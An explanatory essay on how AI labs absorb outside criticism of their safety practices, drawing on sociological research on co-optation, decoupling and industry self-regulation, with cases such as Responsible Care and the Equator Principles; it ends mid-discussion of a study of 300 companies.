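# How AI labs absorb outside criticism of their safety practice, and what survives

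## What it means for a lab to absorb a criticism

An AI lab absorbs a criticism when it takes it up in its words, procedures, staff or rules, whatever happens afterwards. AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop advanced AI models. For as long as labs have released these models, people outside them, and some inside, have criticised how they test, document and restrain the models. Labs have often responded by publishing reports on a model's tests and risks, hiring former critics, giving outside testers access to models before release, and writing policies that set out when they would stop.

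Adopting a criticism sometimes changes which models a lab releases and how those models behave, and sometimes changes little more than the wording of its announcements. Outsiders may need years to tell which has happened.

Critics of AI labs want different things, so a lab can choose which of them to listen to. Academic auditors, who test commercial systems from outside, asked companies to measure whether their products work worse for some groups of people than others. The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), found that face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Ethics scholars asked companies to document what data went into a model, what it is for and where it fails. AI safety researchers, who worry about models that could help someone build a weapon or escape their makers' control, asked for tests of dangerous capabilities and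 a promise to halt training or release if safeguards fell behind those capabilities. Journalists have mostly wanted facts that companies would rather not disclose, and staff have wanted to be able to disclose such facts without losing their jobs or shares. The groups also disagree at times, and some ethics scholars regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from harms already under way.

### Co-optation in the Tennessee Valley

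The suspicion that an organisation can neutralise its critics by letting them in is much older than AI. Its standard source is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the American sociologist Philip Selznick. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal agency that Congress set up in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity, make fertiliser and develop one of the poorest regions of the United States. The region's powerful institutions had reason to be wary of a large new agency from Washington. The TVA's leaders adopted what they called a grass-roots policy of working through state and local bodies rather than bypassing them. Selznick saw in this a more general mechanism that he called co-optation, in which an organisation brings new elements into its leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence.

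He distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, the organisation gives outsiders a visible place, such as a seat on a committee or a local association with its own officers. The outsiders share responsibility for decisions and some of the work of carrying them out, while the organisation gains legitimacy and keeps the power to decide. The county farmers' associations that helped run the TVA's fertiliser demonstrations were an example. In informal co-optation, the organisation lets a group strong enough to hurt it shape policy, usually without announcing this, because an open admission would undermine its claim to serve everybody.

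The strong group in the valley was the farming establishment: the state agricultural colleges, their extension services (which sent advisers out to farmers) and the American Farm Bureau Federation, the main lobby of the better-off farmers. The TVA handed much of its farm programme to the colleges, and people who shared the colleges' outlook ran its own agricultural department. The farm interests defended the agency when others attacked it, but they also changed it. The agriculturalists inside the TVA fought other federal agencies that were trying to help tenants and poor farmers, and got the TVA to abandon its policy of keeping a protective belt of public land around its reservoirs. Black farmers and Black colleges had little part in the programme.

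So influence ran both ways, through the informal channel. People with independent power shaped policy, while those given visible seats got work and responsibility instead. Applied to AI labs, this suggests that a critic's place on an advisory board is weak evidence of influence, and that a lab may yield to someone who sits on no board. Selznick studied one agency, but later quantitative work also suggests that it matters who gets absorbed. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, an analysis of performance data from 500 organisations over five years, found that the outside bodies in a public organisation's network can tilt its actions towards its more advantaged clients.

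Later writers have tended to use "co-optation" more negatively. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter on Selznick's legacy, treats it as a pernicious method in which leaders invite others to share power but intend to keep it for themselves. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, define it as absorbing contenders, or getting them to work with you, "without giving them any new advantages". In their account, the contenders no longer appear independent, so they lose their legitimacy and become politically irrelevant.

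There is a real danger that critics gain nothing from co-optation, but that should not be part of the definition. If it were, calling a lab's advisory board "co-optation" would assume that the critics gained nothing, which is what needs to be shown. Selznick's own wording is more useful because it leaves the result open. Co-optation removes a threat to the organisation, and whether it also gives the critics what they asked for is a matter for evidence.

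### Recognition and results

The sociologist William Gamson separated those two matters. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied what he called challenging groups, such as unions and reform movements. For each group, he asked whether its target came to accept it as a legitimate representative of the interests it spoke for, and whether it won new advantages, meaning the benefits it had sought from the target. The two answers combine to give four possible outcomes.

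| | The group won new advantages | The group won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **The target accepted the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **The target did not accept the group** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

In this table, co-optation has the narrower sense of recognition without results. Pre-emption is results without recognition, and people who study companies tend to overlook it. If an auditor reports a flaw and the lab quietly fixes the model but never answers the letter, the lab has pre-empted the criticism. The auditor has good reason to feel snubbed, but users get the fix the auditor wanted for them. If the lab instead invites the auditor to join a panel, thanks them in public and ships the flawed model, it has co-opted them.

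Gamson drew 53 groups at random from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter on this research, reports that 58% of them won acceptance, new advantages or both, and that the other 42% won neither, an outcome classed as collapse. Groups that formally split (43% of the sample) did worse, as did groups that wanted to replace their opponents rather than change what they did. Groups that could harm their target did better than average.

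The 58% includes groups that won only acceptance, so it can overstate how often protest changed what the target did. Another finding, about how groups are organised, bears directly on labs. Gamson thought that centralised, bureaucratic groups, with a clear leadership, a written constitution and a membership list, were more likely to succeed. When the sociologists John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross reanalysed his data in 1981, they found that these features helped a group win acceptance but did not improve its chances of winning new advantages. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* offers a plausible reason: such a group has leaders the target can talk to.

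Gamson's groups are a distant comparison for AI critics. They were mostly trying to influence governments and employers, none of them had to judge the inner workings of a technical product, and his period ended in 1945. Still, the difference between what gets a group accepted and what gets it results should worry anyone who counts partnerships as results. Labs find it easiest to deal with critics that are organisations with a director, an office and someone to sign the confidentiality agreement. Research on movements also describes a "radical flank effect", in which radicals make moderates more attractive as negotiating partners. A lab that faces calls to shut down may welcome a request for better documentation. That helps the moderates, but it is weak evidence that the documentation will do any good.

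### Policies, practices and ends

It can be hard to tell whether a company's critics have won, because the company usually grants them a policy, and the policy may never reach the people who do the work. Sociologists call this gap decoupling, an idea from *Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society regards them as marks of a properly run organisation. A planning department or a safety office makes a company look responsible, which brings it support and money. But the formal rules often get in the way of the work or contradict one another, so the organisation keeps them on display, lets its staff carry on much as before, and avoids inspecting itself too closely. This can happen without any planned deception if everyone assumes in good faith that somebody else is following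 the rules.

In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* revised the idea by distinguishing two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but does not carry it out. This is the gap Meyer and Rowan had in mind, and Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) call it the "classic" notion in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy faithfully, perhaps at some expense, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential of the two. Demands for accountability and transparency make it harder for organisations to neglect their own policies, but they do not ensure that those policies work.

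Bromley and Powell expected trouble above all where it is unclear how means relate to ends. AI testing fits that condition fairly well, since researchers often do not know how closely a model's test score tracks the harm it will do in use. Bromley and Powell named three consequences: internal structures become more complex, the organisation reforms itself perpetually, and resources drift away from its core goals. Most observers would see a growing safety department, a policy revised every year and a longer report with each model as signs that a lab is serious about safety. Bromley and Powell's account would also predict them in a lab whose safety work has become disconnected from its purpose.

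*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a paper on corporate social responsibility, urges researchers to study how companies' responsible-business activities affect society and the environment, rather than whether companies carry them out. For AI labs, that means examining what happened to a model after a test, not just whether the test took place.

### Telling co-optation from its neighbours

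Critics of the labs also speak of ethics washing, which means displaying ethical commitments mainly to improve a reputation or avert regulation. It overlaps with co-optation, but either can happen without the other. A company can publish principles without involving any critics, or co-opt a critic in private without improving its image. Ethics washing is also a charge about motive, and a commitment made for show may still bind the company later if customers or courts come to rely on it.

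Regulatory capture occurs when a public regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. A lab that hires its sharpest academic critic has not captured a regulator, because the critic held no public power. But co-optation and capture can be hard to distinguish. From the Tennessee farm lobby's side, Selznick's informal co-optation looks very much like the capture of a public agency.

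Honest failure is the hardest explanation to rule out. A company may mean what it promised but lack the skill, the staff or the internal agreement to do it. For *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm had no company-wide response and its managers improvised locally, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Managers tended to fake compliance where outsiders knew much less than the firm did, and to muddle through where outsiders wanted incompatible things. Both conditions apply to AI labs, which know far more about their models than anyone else does and whose critics disagree about what they should do. A gap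 between a lab's policy and its practice therefore does not show bad faith, and outsiders will rarely have enough interviews with insiders to determine the cause.

### Judging an adoption by what changed

Conduct is a better starting point, then, because outsiders can sometimes observe it. When a company adopts a criticism, it may change its vocabulary, its procedures or its outcomes. New vocabulary includes principles, job titles or a section on fairness in a model's documentation. New procedures are routines that staff actually follow. New outcomes are changes in the company's products or decisions. A company can stop at any of these levels.

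How much a lab gives up to make a change also matters, because a lab can make an easy change with almost any motive and almost any degree of commitment. A company that cared only about appearances would usually look for something easier than delaying a release, giving up a customer or publishing an embarrassing result. Whether the change lasts matters too. Companies make many of their promises while the press is watching, and the real test comes only after attention has moved on or a competitor has pulled ahead.

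The last question is whether the change would have happened without the criticism, a problem that researchers who study social movements have struggled with for decades. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* gives the example of Black voter turnout in the American South, which rose dramatically in the civil rights era. Three-quarters of the rise came before the legislation of 1964 and 1965, which would seem the obvious explanation. Testimony is of limited help because people in authority dislike admitting that protesters swayed them. When one researcher interviewed former officials about the movement against the Vietnam War, he asked what about it had caught their attention instead of whether it had affected their decisions. Companies may also do the opposite and thank their critics for a change they had already decided to make. Better evidence comes from timing, internal documents, and similar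 companies that nobody criticised.

Critics can also influence policies they didn't ask for. The Townsend Movement of the 1930s demanded $200 a month for every American aged sixty or over and never got it, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935. Someone who counted only the demands that were met would call the movement a failure.

In a hypothetical case, an outside auditor finds that a lab's hiring assistant rates a CV lower when the name suggests a Black applicant. Newspapers report the finding. The lab announces that it will test every model for bias before release, and it hires the auditor to help.

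The lab has adopted the vocabulary of the criticism. It now writes about fairness in its announcements and has a head of responsible hiring technology. If no team runs the test, the lab has changed its stated policy but not its practice, which is called policy–practice decoupling, and job applicants are no better off.

At the level of procedure, a team runs the test before every release and reports the scores in the system card, the document that a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Applicants may still be no better off, perhaps because the test consists of short quiz questions that look nothing like a CV, or because the team has no authority to hold a model back. In that case the lab is doing what it promised without helping applicants, which is means–ends decoupling. If the auditor, now an employee, has also stopped publishing audits, the lab has removed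 a threat by hiring its critic, which puts the case in Gamson's co-optation cell.

At the level of outcome, absorbing the criticism means that the gap in ratings shrinks in the product employers use, or that the lab withdraws the feature until it does. How much this reveals about the lab depends on what the lab gave up to do it, and on whether it still runs the test two years later, when the reporters have gone and the team has lost half its staff. A six-week delay while a competitor launched a rival product reveals much more than a correction that took an engineer one afternoon. Applicants benefit equally whether the auditor or a customer prompted the change, but the auditor may deserve less credit than the newspapers gave if the lab's largest customer had already refused to renew its contract without such a test.

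Most releases would not show whether a lab has absorbed the criticism. If every model passes the test, an observer cannot tell whether the lab builds fair models or its test is too easy. The observer would learn more from what the lab does when a model fails a week before launch.

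## The case that absorption disarms criticism

On the most pessimistic view of absorption, the lab with the hiring assistant gains more from the episode than its critics do, even if it runs its bias test faithfully for years. Suppose the auditor had asked for both a bias test and a rule that a person must read every CV before an employer rejects the applicant. The test takes a few engineers and makes the product easier to sell, while the rule would remove most of the reason to buy it. So the lab adopts the test and announces it. Employers tell applicants that the software has passed, reporters turn to other stories, and a legislator who was drafting a bill on automated rejections decides that the industry is already dealing with the problem. People then stop asking for the rule, though nobody has refused it.

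The argument has four premises:

1. The company decides which part of a criticism to adopt.
2. It picks a part that is compatible with its business.
3. The adoption reassures the public and regulators.
4. The demand that would have cost the company most disappears from the debate.

No one in this example has to be cynical. The engineers may be proud of their test, and it may even make the software treat Black applicants better than before. The argument therefore does not depend on decoupling of either kind, which makes it harder to answer than the charge that labs are lying. But it does depend heavily on its last two premises. The first two are true of almost any voluntary measure, and on their own they show only that companies prefer easy concessions to difficult ones.

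### Two mechanisms from sociology

The French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello made the most sweeping version of this argument in a 1999 book, which they summarised for English-speaking readers in *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (2002). They begin by contrasting two periods in France. From 1968 to 1978 the country had aggressive social movements, very active unions and a shift of income towards wage-earners, but by 1985 to 1995 this had changed considerably. They explain the change by distinguishing two traditions of criticism. In the social critique, people attack capitalism for poverty, inequality and exploitation. In the artistic critique, they attack it as oppressive and inauthentic, and ask for autonomy and creativity. French employers first answered the unrest with pay and job security, which was very costly, and then found the artistic critique more useful to them.

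*A New Spirit of Capitalism*, Budgen's review of the book, lists the reforms that followed: flexible working, subcontracting, teams, multi-skilling and "flat" management. They met some of the artistic critique's demands in ways that suited profit-making, and they disarmed a challenge that had reached even younger managers. Workers who had wanted more freedom got some of it, often with less job security.

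It is less clear that absorption quietened the critics. Budgen notes that firms were also reacting to poor profits and a crisis of authority at work. In *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, a retrospective essay for his English publisher, Verso, Boltanski gives a large role to mass unemployment, which he attributes mainly to the relocation of production to low-wage countries. A union whose members are losing their jobs may go quiet regardless of what management has learned from its critics. Capitalism also did not absorb all the criticism of 1968. Boltanski points out that feminism, demands for autonomy and ecological awareness helped to win new legal freedoms during the same era, though these remain contested and fragile.

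Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, described a narrower mechanism and had better data for it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues traced how these structures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and later in court, where judges took them as signs that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman used the term legal endogeneity for this process, in which organisations help decide the meaning of the laws meant to govern them.

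*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), by Krieger, Best and Edelman, examined a representative sample of federal rulings from the first 35 years after the Act. It found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the mere presence of such structures. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's last book, describes practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little about it. Court opinions cannot show how many of the losing employees had suffered discrimination, so the statistics are better evidence of how judges decide cases than of what happens in workplaces.

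Even so, Edelman's work explains, as the French story does not, how critics can lose leverage when organizations adopt their ideas, even if the public is not gullible. This can happen if a judge relies on something that is easier to check than the truth. AI regulators may be tempted to do the same, now that state and EU laws refer to safety frameworks, a kind of document that labs devised for themselves.

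### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides the best-measured case. Americans turned against the whole industry after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox observed in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a firm could meet it by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves, and a board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling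 short.

King and Lenox used mandatory government reports on toxic emissions from 3,606 US facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Firms that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than their peers, and after joining they improved no faster than firms outside the program. In some models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms.

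Meanwhile the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Firms that had not joined Responsible Care accounted for the acceleration after 1990, so the total alone could have earned the programme undeserved credit. King and Lenox suggest, as one interpretation, that the programme drew outside attention towards non-members. If so, it did reassure people about its members, which is about the closest this research comes to directly supporting the third premise.

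Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to correct for differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year at the time.

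The programme seems to have done far better on accidents, and members' plants probably had markedly fewer than they would have had without it. A blanket dismissal of Responsible Care would miss this benefit. The result also fits the second premise rather well, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the company.

The industry then absorbed the criticism of Responsible Care too. King and Lenox had proposed that informed outsiders, such as independent certifiers, check on members and have the power to punish them. According to a federal report that King cites in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, where he works, this research had a direct role in improving the programme. From 2005, members had to obtain outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party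 Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tracked 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. The association had changed a procedure in the direction its critics wanted, without a measurable effect on either outcome, though both studies could have missed a small benefit.

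### Organic and fair trade labels

Unlike chemical companies, which wrote their own rules from the start, the big food companies had to enter schemes that other people had built. Organic farming and fair trade began as alternatives to those companies, with their own standards. In *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards*, Jaffee and Howard (2010) used case studies to compare how the two sets of standards developed, chiefly in the United States. They did not statistically test what the labels achieved. They argue that large firms took part in ways that helped the firms grow and defused threats to their margins and to their existing ways of producing, pricing and trading.

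Organic and fair trade labels show how absorption can disarm criticism. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that government regulations wrongly allowed synthetic substances in the processing of food sold as organic. The industry's trade association lobbied Congress, which changed the law within the year so that manufacturers could keep using the substances. In 2000, after fair trade campaigners threatened protests at its shops, Starbucks agreed to sell some certified coffee. It could then display the label on that coffee while buying the great majority of its beans on other terms.

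But the organic movement also won a large fight. When the US Department of Agriculture proposed its first national organic rule in 1997, it did not rule out genetically modified crops, irradiated food or sewage sludge as fertiliser. The department received more than 275,000 public comments, most of them hostile, and excluded all three. The benefit of keeping synthetic pesticides off a field also doesn't depend on who owns it. The label mostly failed to protect the other half of the original idea, a food system of small farms selling close to home, which large companies could not have adopted without breaking themselves up. Whether readers call this co-optation will depend on whether they cared more about farming methods or small local farms.

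### Ethics washing and its relatives

In AI, this argument is usually called ethics washing. The technology-policy scholar Ben Wagner made an early version of it in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), warning that ethical frameworks had become a soft alternative to law and that companies could shop among the many on offer for one they liked. He was still willing to take frameworks seriously if they met certain conditions, including participation by outsiders, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law.

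Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, cites a review of 36 prominent sets of AI principles in which the number issued each year rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Microsoft's included the statement that AI systems "should treat all people fairly". Green objects that such statements are hard to disagree with. The scandals that started the debate had exposed sharp conflicts of interest, and in Green's view the principles hid these behind broad agreement. Green thinks the real dispute is about what "ethics" requires and who has the authority to decide.

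There is some evidence that companies' answers to criticism favour problems with technical fixes. *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network* (Steinhoff, 2023) cites a survey of ethics guidelines that found they mostly covered accountability, privacy and fairness, for which engineers have or can develop technical fixes. The guidelines rarely discussed care, welfare or ecological effects. The paper also cites a study of 211 software companies in which ethics guidelines had no notable effect on practice. The second premise predicts the survey's result, but guideline writers with no company to protect might also favour problems they know how to solve.

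A company can filter criticism in this way without anyone deciding to. *Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, describes the "ethics owners" whom Silicon Valley firms made responsible for ethics. These employees have to turn outside criticism into work that colleagues will accept, in companies that assume talented engineers can be trusted to sort problems out, the solution to a problem is usually more technology, and whatever a firm does must make sense in the market. A proposal for a fairness tool fits these assumptions easily, while a proposal not to build the product is hard to reconcile with any of them. An ethics owner who pushes for the tool and drops the other proposal may be doing the most useful thing they can at the time, but the company still ends up filtering out the criticism that challenges its assumptions.

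Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) go further in *Economies of Virtue*, describing ethics as a commodity that circulates between technology companies and the researchers they fund. They argue that AI ethics is useful to the companies, whether through research grants or through bodies such as the ethics council that Google set up in 2019 and dissolved within about a week. They therefore doubt detractors' claim that AI ethics does "nothing at all".

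Labs now speak more about safety than about ethics, and Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, have extended the argument to the language of safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse labs and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing the established terms and methods of safety engineering with ill-defined substitutes. In fields such as nuclear power, engineers have to show that a system stays below a level of risk that society has accepted. No public process has set such a level for AI, so labs have in effect been setting their own. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about military uses, where they expect the looser standard to put lives at risk.

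Their charge is more precise than most accusations of ethics washing, because they name what was lost, a threshold set by someone other than the developer. It does not establish that labs changed the terms to get rid of that threshold. A nuclear plant has a known design and known operating conditions, while a general-purpose model may help with homework in one conversation and a chemistry problem in the next. Engineers might have needed new methods in any case, but those methods would not have required letting the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

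### The burden-of-proof argument against evaluations

People who fear that AI could wipe out humanity make a similar complaint about third-party evaluation, a reform that came from their own side. Groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute test new models for dangerous capabilities. In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argues that this work does harm. Leading experts have warned of extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely it is and how to make very advanced systems safe. The essay argues that a company should therefore have to prove that its research will not kill everyone before it carries on. Evaluation instead lets the company carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous.

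The author wants proof that a model is safe, which evaluators admit they cannot supply. The UK institute says that its goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'". The author also knew of no model that an external evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment. It is easier for a lab to let outsiders test a model than to stop until it can show that the model is safe. According to the author, labs agreed to the testing, got free testing and good publicity from it, and drew people and money away from campaigning for a stop.

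Readers who replied to the essay made two good points. First, they argued that the burden already lay with the public. A company may build any product that no law forbids, and anyone who wants a law has to persuade legislators. US drug regulation grew in stages, and manufacturers did not have to prove both safety and efficacy until 1962, after a disaster caused a public outcry. Second, they argued that a law needs some means of enforcement, and that legislators will find it easier to require a test that already exists. That reverses the fourth premise, since the easier concession would then make the harder one more likely.

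The essay's critics are right about the law, because evaluators could not have relieved companies of a legal burden that companies never had. The essay's better claim is that without evaluations, more people would have campaigned for strict limits and the public would have been more alarmed. This could be true, but the essay offers little evidence for it beyond the author's experience, and some of the people who now test models might otherwise have gone to work for a lab rather than campaigned.

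### Where the argument overreaches

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that companies use ethics as a cover. But in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti objects when some critics conclude that ethics itself is a public-relations exercise or an ivory-tower distraction from politics. For Bietti, ethics is a way of inquiring into what a better world would be, and an advisory board is only one of the things people do in its name. This argument doesn't defend any particular ethics board, but it matters in practice. Someone who calls a lab's principles a sham is relying on a view of what the lab ought to do, and critics who give up the word "ethics" leave the lab free to define it.

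Steinhoff argues that the charge of "washing" is true but explains too little. Many of the people who work on AI ethics are academics, activists or small organisations, and some are in open conflict with the large companies, so it is odd to treat the whole field as a cover for those companies. Research on greenwashing, from which the term derives, also suggests that audiences are not easily fooled, which counts against the third premise, at least for the public. It does not undermine Edelman's mechanism, because a court or regulator may accept a symbol for convenience without being fooled by it.

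Steinhoff proposes instead that the large companies treat AI ethics as a "subordinated innovation network", in which they indirectly steer researchers they do not employ and then use the results in their business. This would explain why firms spend money on ethics work that impresses nobody. But Steinhoff also holds, drawing on Karl Marx and Milton Friedman, that ethics and capital are incompatible by definition. If so, nothing a company did could count as an ethical improvement, and there would be little point in examining what companies do.

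The choice of cases is a more ordinary weakness. Scholars tend to study programmes that promised much and disappointed, and a lab that quietly fixes a flaw leaves no scandal to study. The wider evidence is mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some studies find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective, while others find them useless or worse. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions even about a single scheme, 33/50, in which US firms pledged to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's programme of self-regulation, which by one detailed account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The nuclear programme covered fewer companies and had the backing of a regulator with the power to punish.

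The argument also risks being impossible to disprove. If a lab refuses a demand, it can be called hostile to criticism. If it grants part of the demand, it can be accused of co-opting the critics, and if it grants the whole, the critics can be said to have asked for too little. To avoid this, someone has to record what the critics wanted, and roughly what each demand would cost the company, before the company responds. If the argument is right, support for the costly demands should fall once the company grants a cheap one, and fall further than at similar companies that granted nothing. If a company withdraws a product or delays a release at real expense to meet a demand, that has to count against the argument.

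Even with such a list, critics will disagree about which item mattered most. An auditor who wanted a working test for bias and got one has not been co-opted just because another critic wanted a ban.

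## The case that adopted promises slowly bind the company

Suppose the lab with the hiring assistant announced its bias test only to end the press coverage, and never meant to run it. Critics can still quote the promise. When the next model comes out, a reporter can ask for the score, and "we promised a test but didn't run it" is a worse answer than "we don't do that". Somebody also has to write the fairness section of the system card, so the lab hires a statistician, who would rather report a real number than write filler. A year later, a manager wants to save a week by dropping the test. That would remove the section from the system card, and anyone who had kept the old card would notice.

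People who hold this view can accept most of what the pessimists say about why companies make promises, but they disagree about what happens next. They think an insincere promise is unstable, because critics cite it, staff work on it and the company can't withdraw it quietly. They therefore expect practice to move gradually towards the promise over several years. Meyer and Rowan, by contrast, gave reasons to expect the gap between promise and practice to last.

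### Talk that runs ahead of practice

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen give the best-known academic defence of this view in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an article about corporate social responsibility. They argue that a gap between a company's words and its actions is not necessarily bad and can even stimulate improvement, because talk is itself a kind of action. A chief executive who tells the staff "we don't ship untested models" may be describing the company wrongly, but an engineer who wants another week of testing can repeat the sentence in a meeting. Penttilä, in *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, counts goals, ideals and self-descriptions that an organisation "cannot yet live up to" as aspirations. On this account, critics who insist that companies promise only what they already do would make those companies more honest but lower their standards.

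Some testimony supports this. Lisa Koep interviewed corporate social responsibility professionals in the UK, Ireland and the US, and according to Emerald Publishing she found that public statements triggered action inside their companies and led outsiders to expect results. One executive called such statements a "commitment device". The interviewees produce these statements for a living, so they have some reason to believe in them.

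The same talk can also alienate employees. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, describes managers whose rhetoric mostly persuades themselves. The rhetoric draws the attention of employees, who notice that practice does not match it. If the managers simply carry on, the tension grows and the employees disengage. The article proposes a more "agonistic" rhetoric, roughly one that leaves room for open disagreement. For a lab, this would mean that an engineer who quotes the chief executive's words in a meeting must sometimes be able to win the argument.

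### The banks that signed the Equator Principles

Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, looked for this process among banks that lend to large projects such as dams, mines and power plants. In the early 2000s campaigners targeted ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB over loans they said financed environmental and social damage. A coalition of campaign groups set out its demands in 2002. The four banks and six others responded in June 2003 with the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for judging projects' social and environmental risks. By September 2011, 70 institutions had signed. From 2006 the standard covered about 80% of cross-border project lending, at least on paper.

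In 2004 the campaigners founded BankTrack, a network of 36 groups that monitors the banks' lending. It kept complaining that banks signed the principles and then failed to apply them at the project sites.

Haack and his co-authors conducted 42 interviews with bankers, campaigners and others, and coded more than 750 documents published between 2003 and 2010. Bankers mostly told a story of success, citing how many banks had signed, while critics told one of failure and asked whether signing had changed any loans. Over time both gave way to a third story, in which adoption was only the start of a gradual or "creeping" commitment. By promising to close the gap between their promises and their practice, the banks indirectly admitted that it existed, and the researchers think they talked themselves into correcting it. They call this "tentative evidence" that corporate hypocrisy is a passing phase.

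This conclusion has to be tentative, because it rests on an analysis of what people said about the principles, not on measurements of what happened to rivers and villages near the projects. A story of gradual progress also suits a bank that would like more time, since nobody can say the bank has failed while it is still supposed to be improving. The defenders of slow binding have much the same problem as the pessimists have with partial concessions, because they can explain any broken promise by saying that it is too early to judge. Their claim can be tested only if someone names a date by which the promises should be binding.

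The banks also had an unusual reason to listen to their critics. A bank that finances a project is repaid almost entirely from what the finished project earns, so a campaign that stops a dam can cost the bank its investment. Few critics of AI labs have comparable power to stop a model.

### Staff who inherit a ritual

A promise can also start to change what a company does because of the people hired to keep it. The sociologist András Tilcsik described this in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a study of a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a formal procedure under outside pressure, while its managers went on making decisions much as before. Even following the procedure for show required staff, so the agency brought in people who had the skills for it and believed in it. As their influence grew, practice moved towards the formal procedure.

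This could plausibly happen in a lab, and it could start without the lab's leaders changing their minds. A lab that promises to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs people who know how to run such tests, and most people who have learned how will care about the answer. They will want the test to be done well and a bad result to matter.

Tilcsik studied a single agency, though, and Silicon Valley's "ethics owners" show that new staff may adopt a company's thinking instead of changing it. The outcome probably depends a lot on whether they gain the authority to make decisions.

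### What 300 large companies did next

The best quantitative evidence comes from *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (2015). From 1993 to 2009, McDonnell, King and Soule tracked a random sample of 300 companies that had been in the Fortune 500. They studied whether companies under attack adopt "social management devices", and whether these devices then change how the companies treat the next critic. The two devices they examined were a public report on social responsibility and a board committee in charge of it.

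Companies that had faced more boycotts and more shareholder proposals on social issues were more likely to issue a social-responsibility report or set up a committee the following year. These were rarely direct concessions. Activists filed 194 proposals asking for a social-responsibility report or more disclosure in one, but only three companies issued their first report in the year after such a request.

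To answer the second question, the study scored each company's response to shareholder proposals on social issues. Such proposals rarely win a vote, but they can still influence a company. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) gives the example of a 2011 proposal that McDonald's replace its foam cups. It failed, but within two years the company had started using paper cups in its US restaurants. A company scored 1 if it agreed to everything shareholders proposed in a year and −1 if it asked the regulator for permission to keep every proposal off the ballot. Letting proposals go to a vote counted as neutral. The study then paired 121 adoptions of a report or committee with 121 companies that had been about equally likely to adopt one in the same year but did not.

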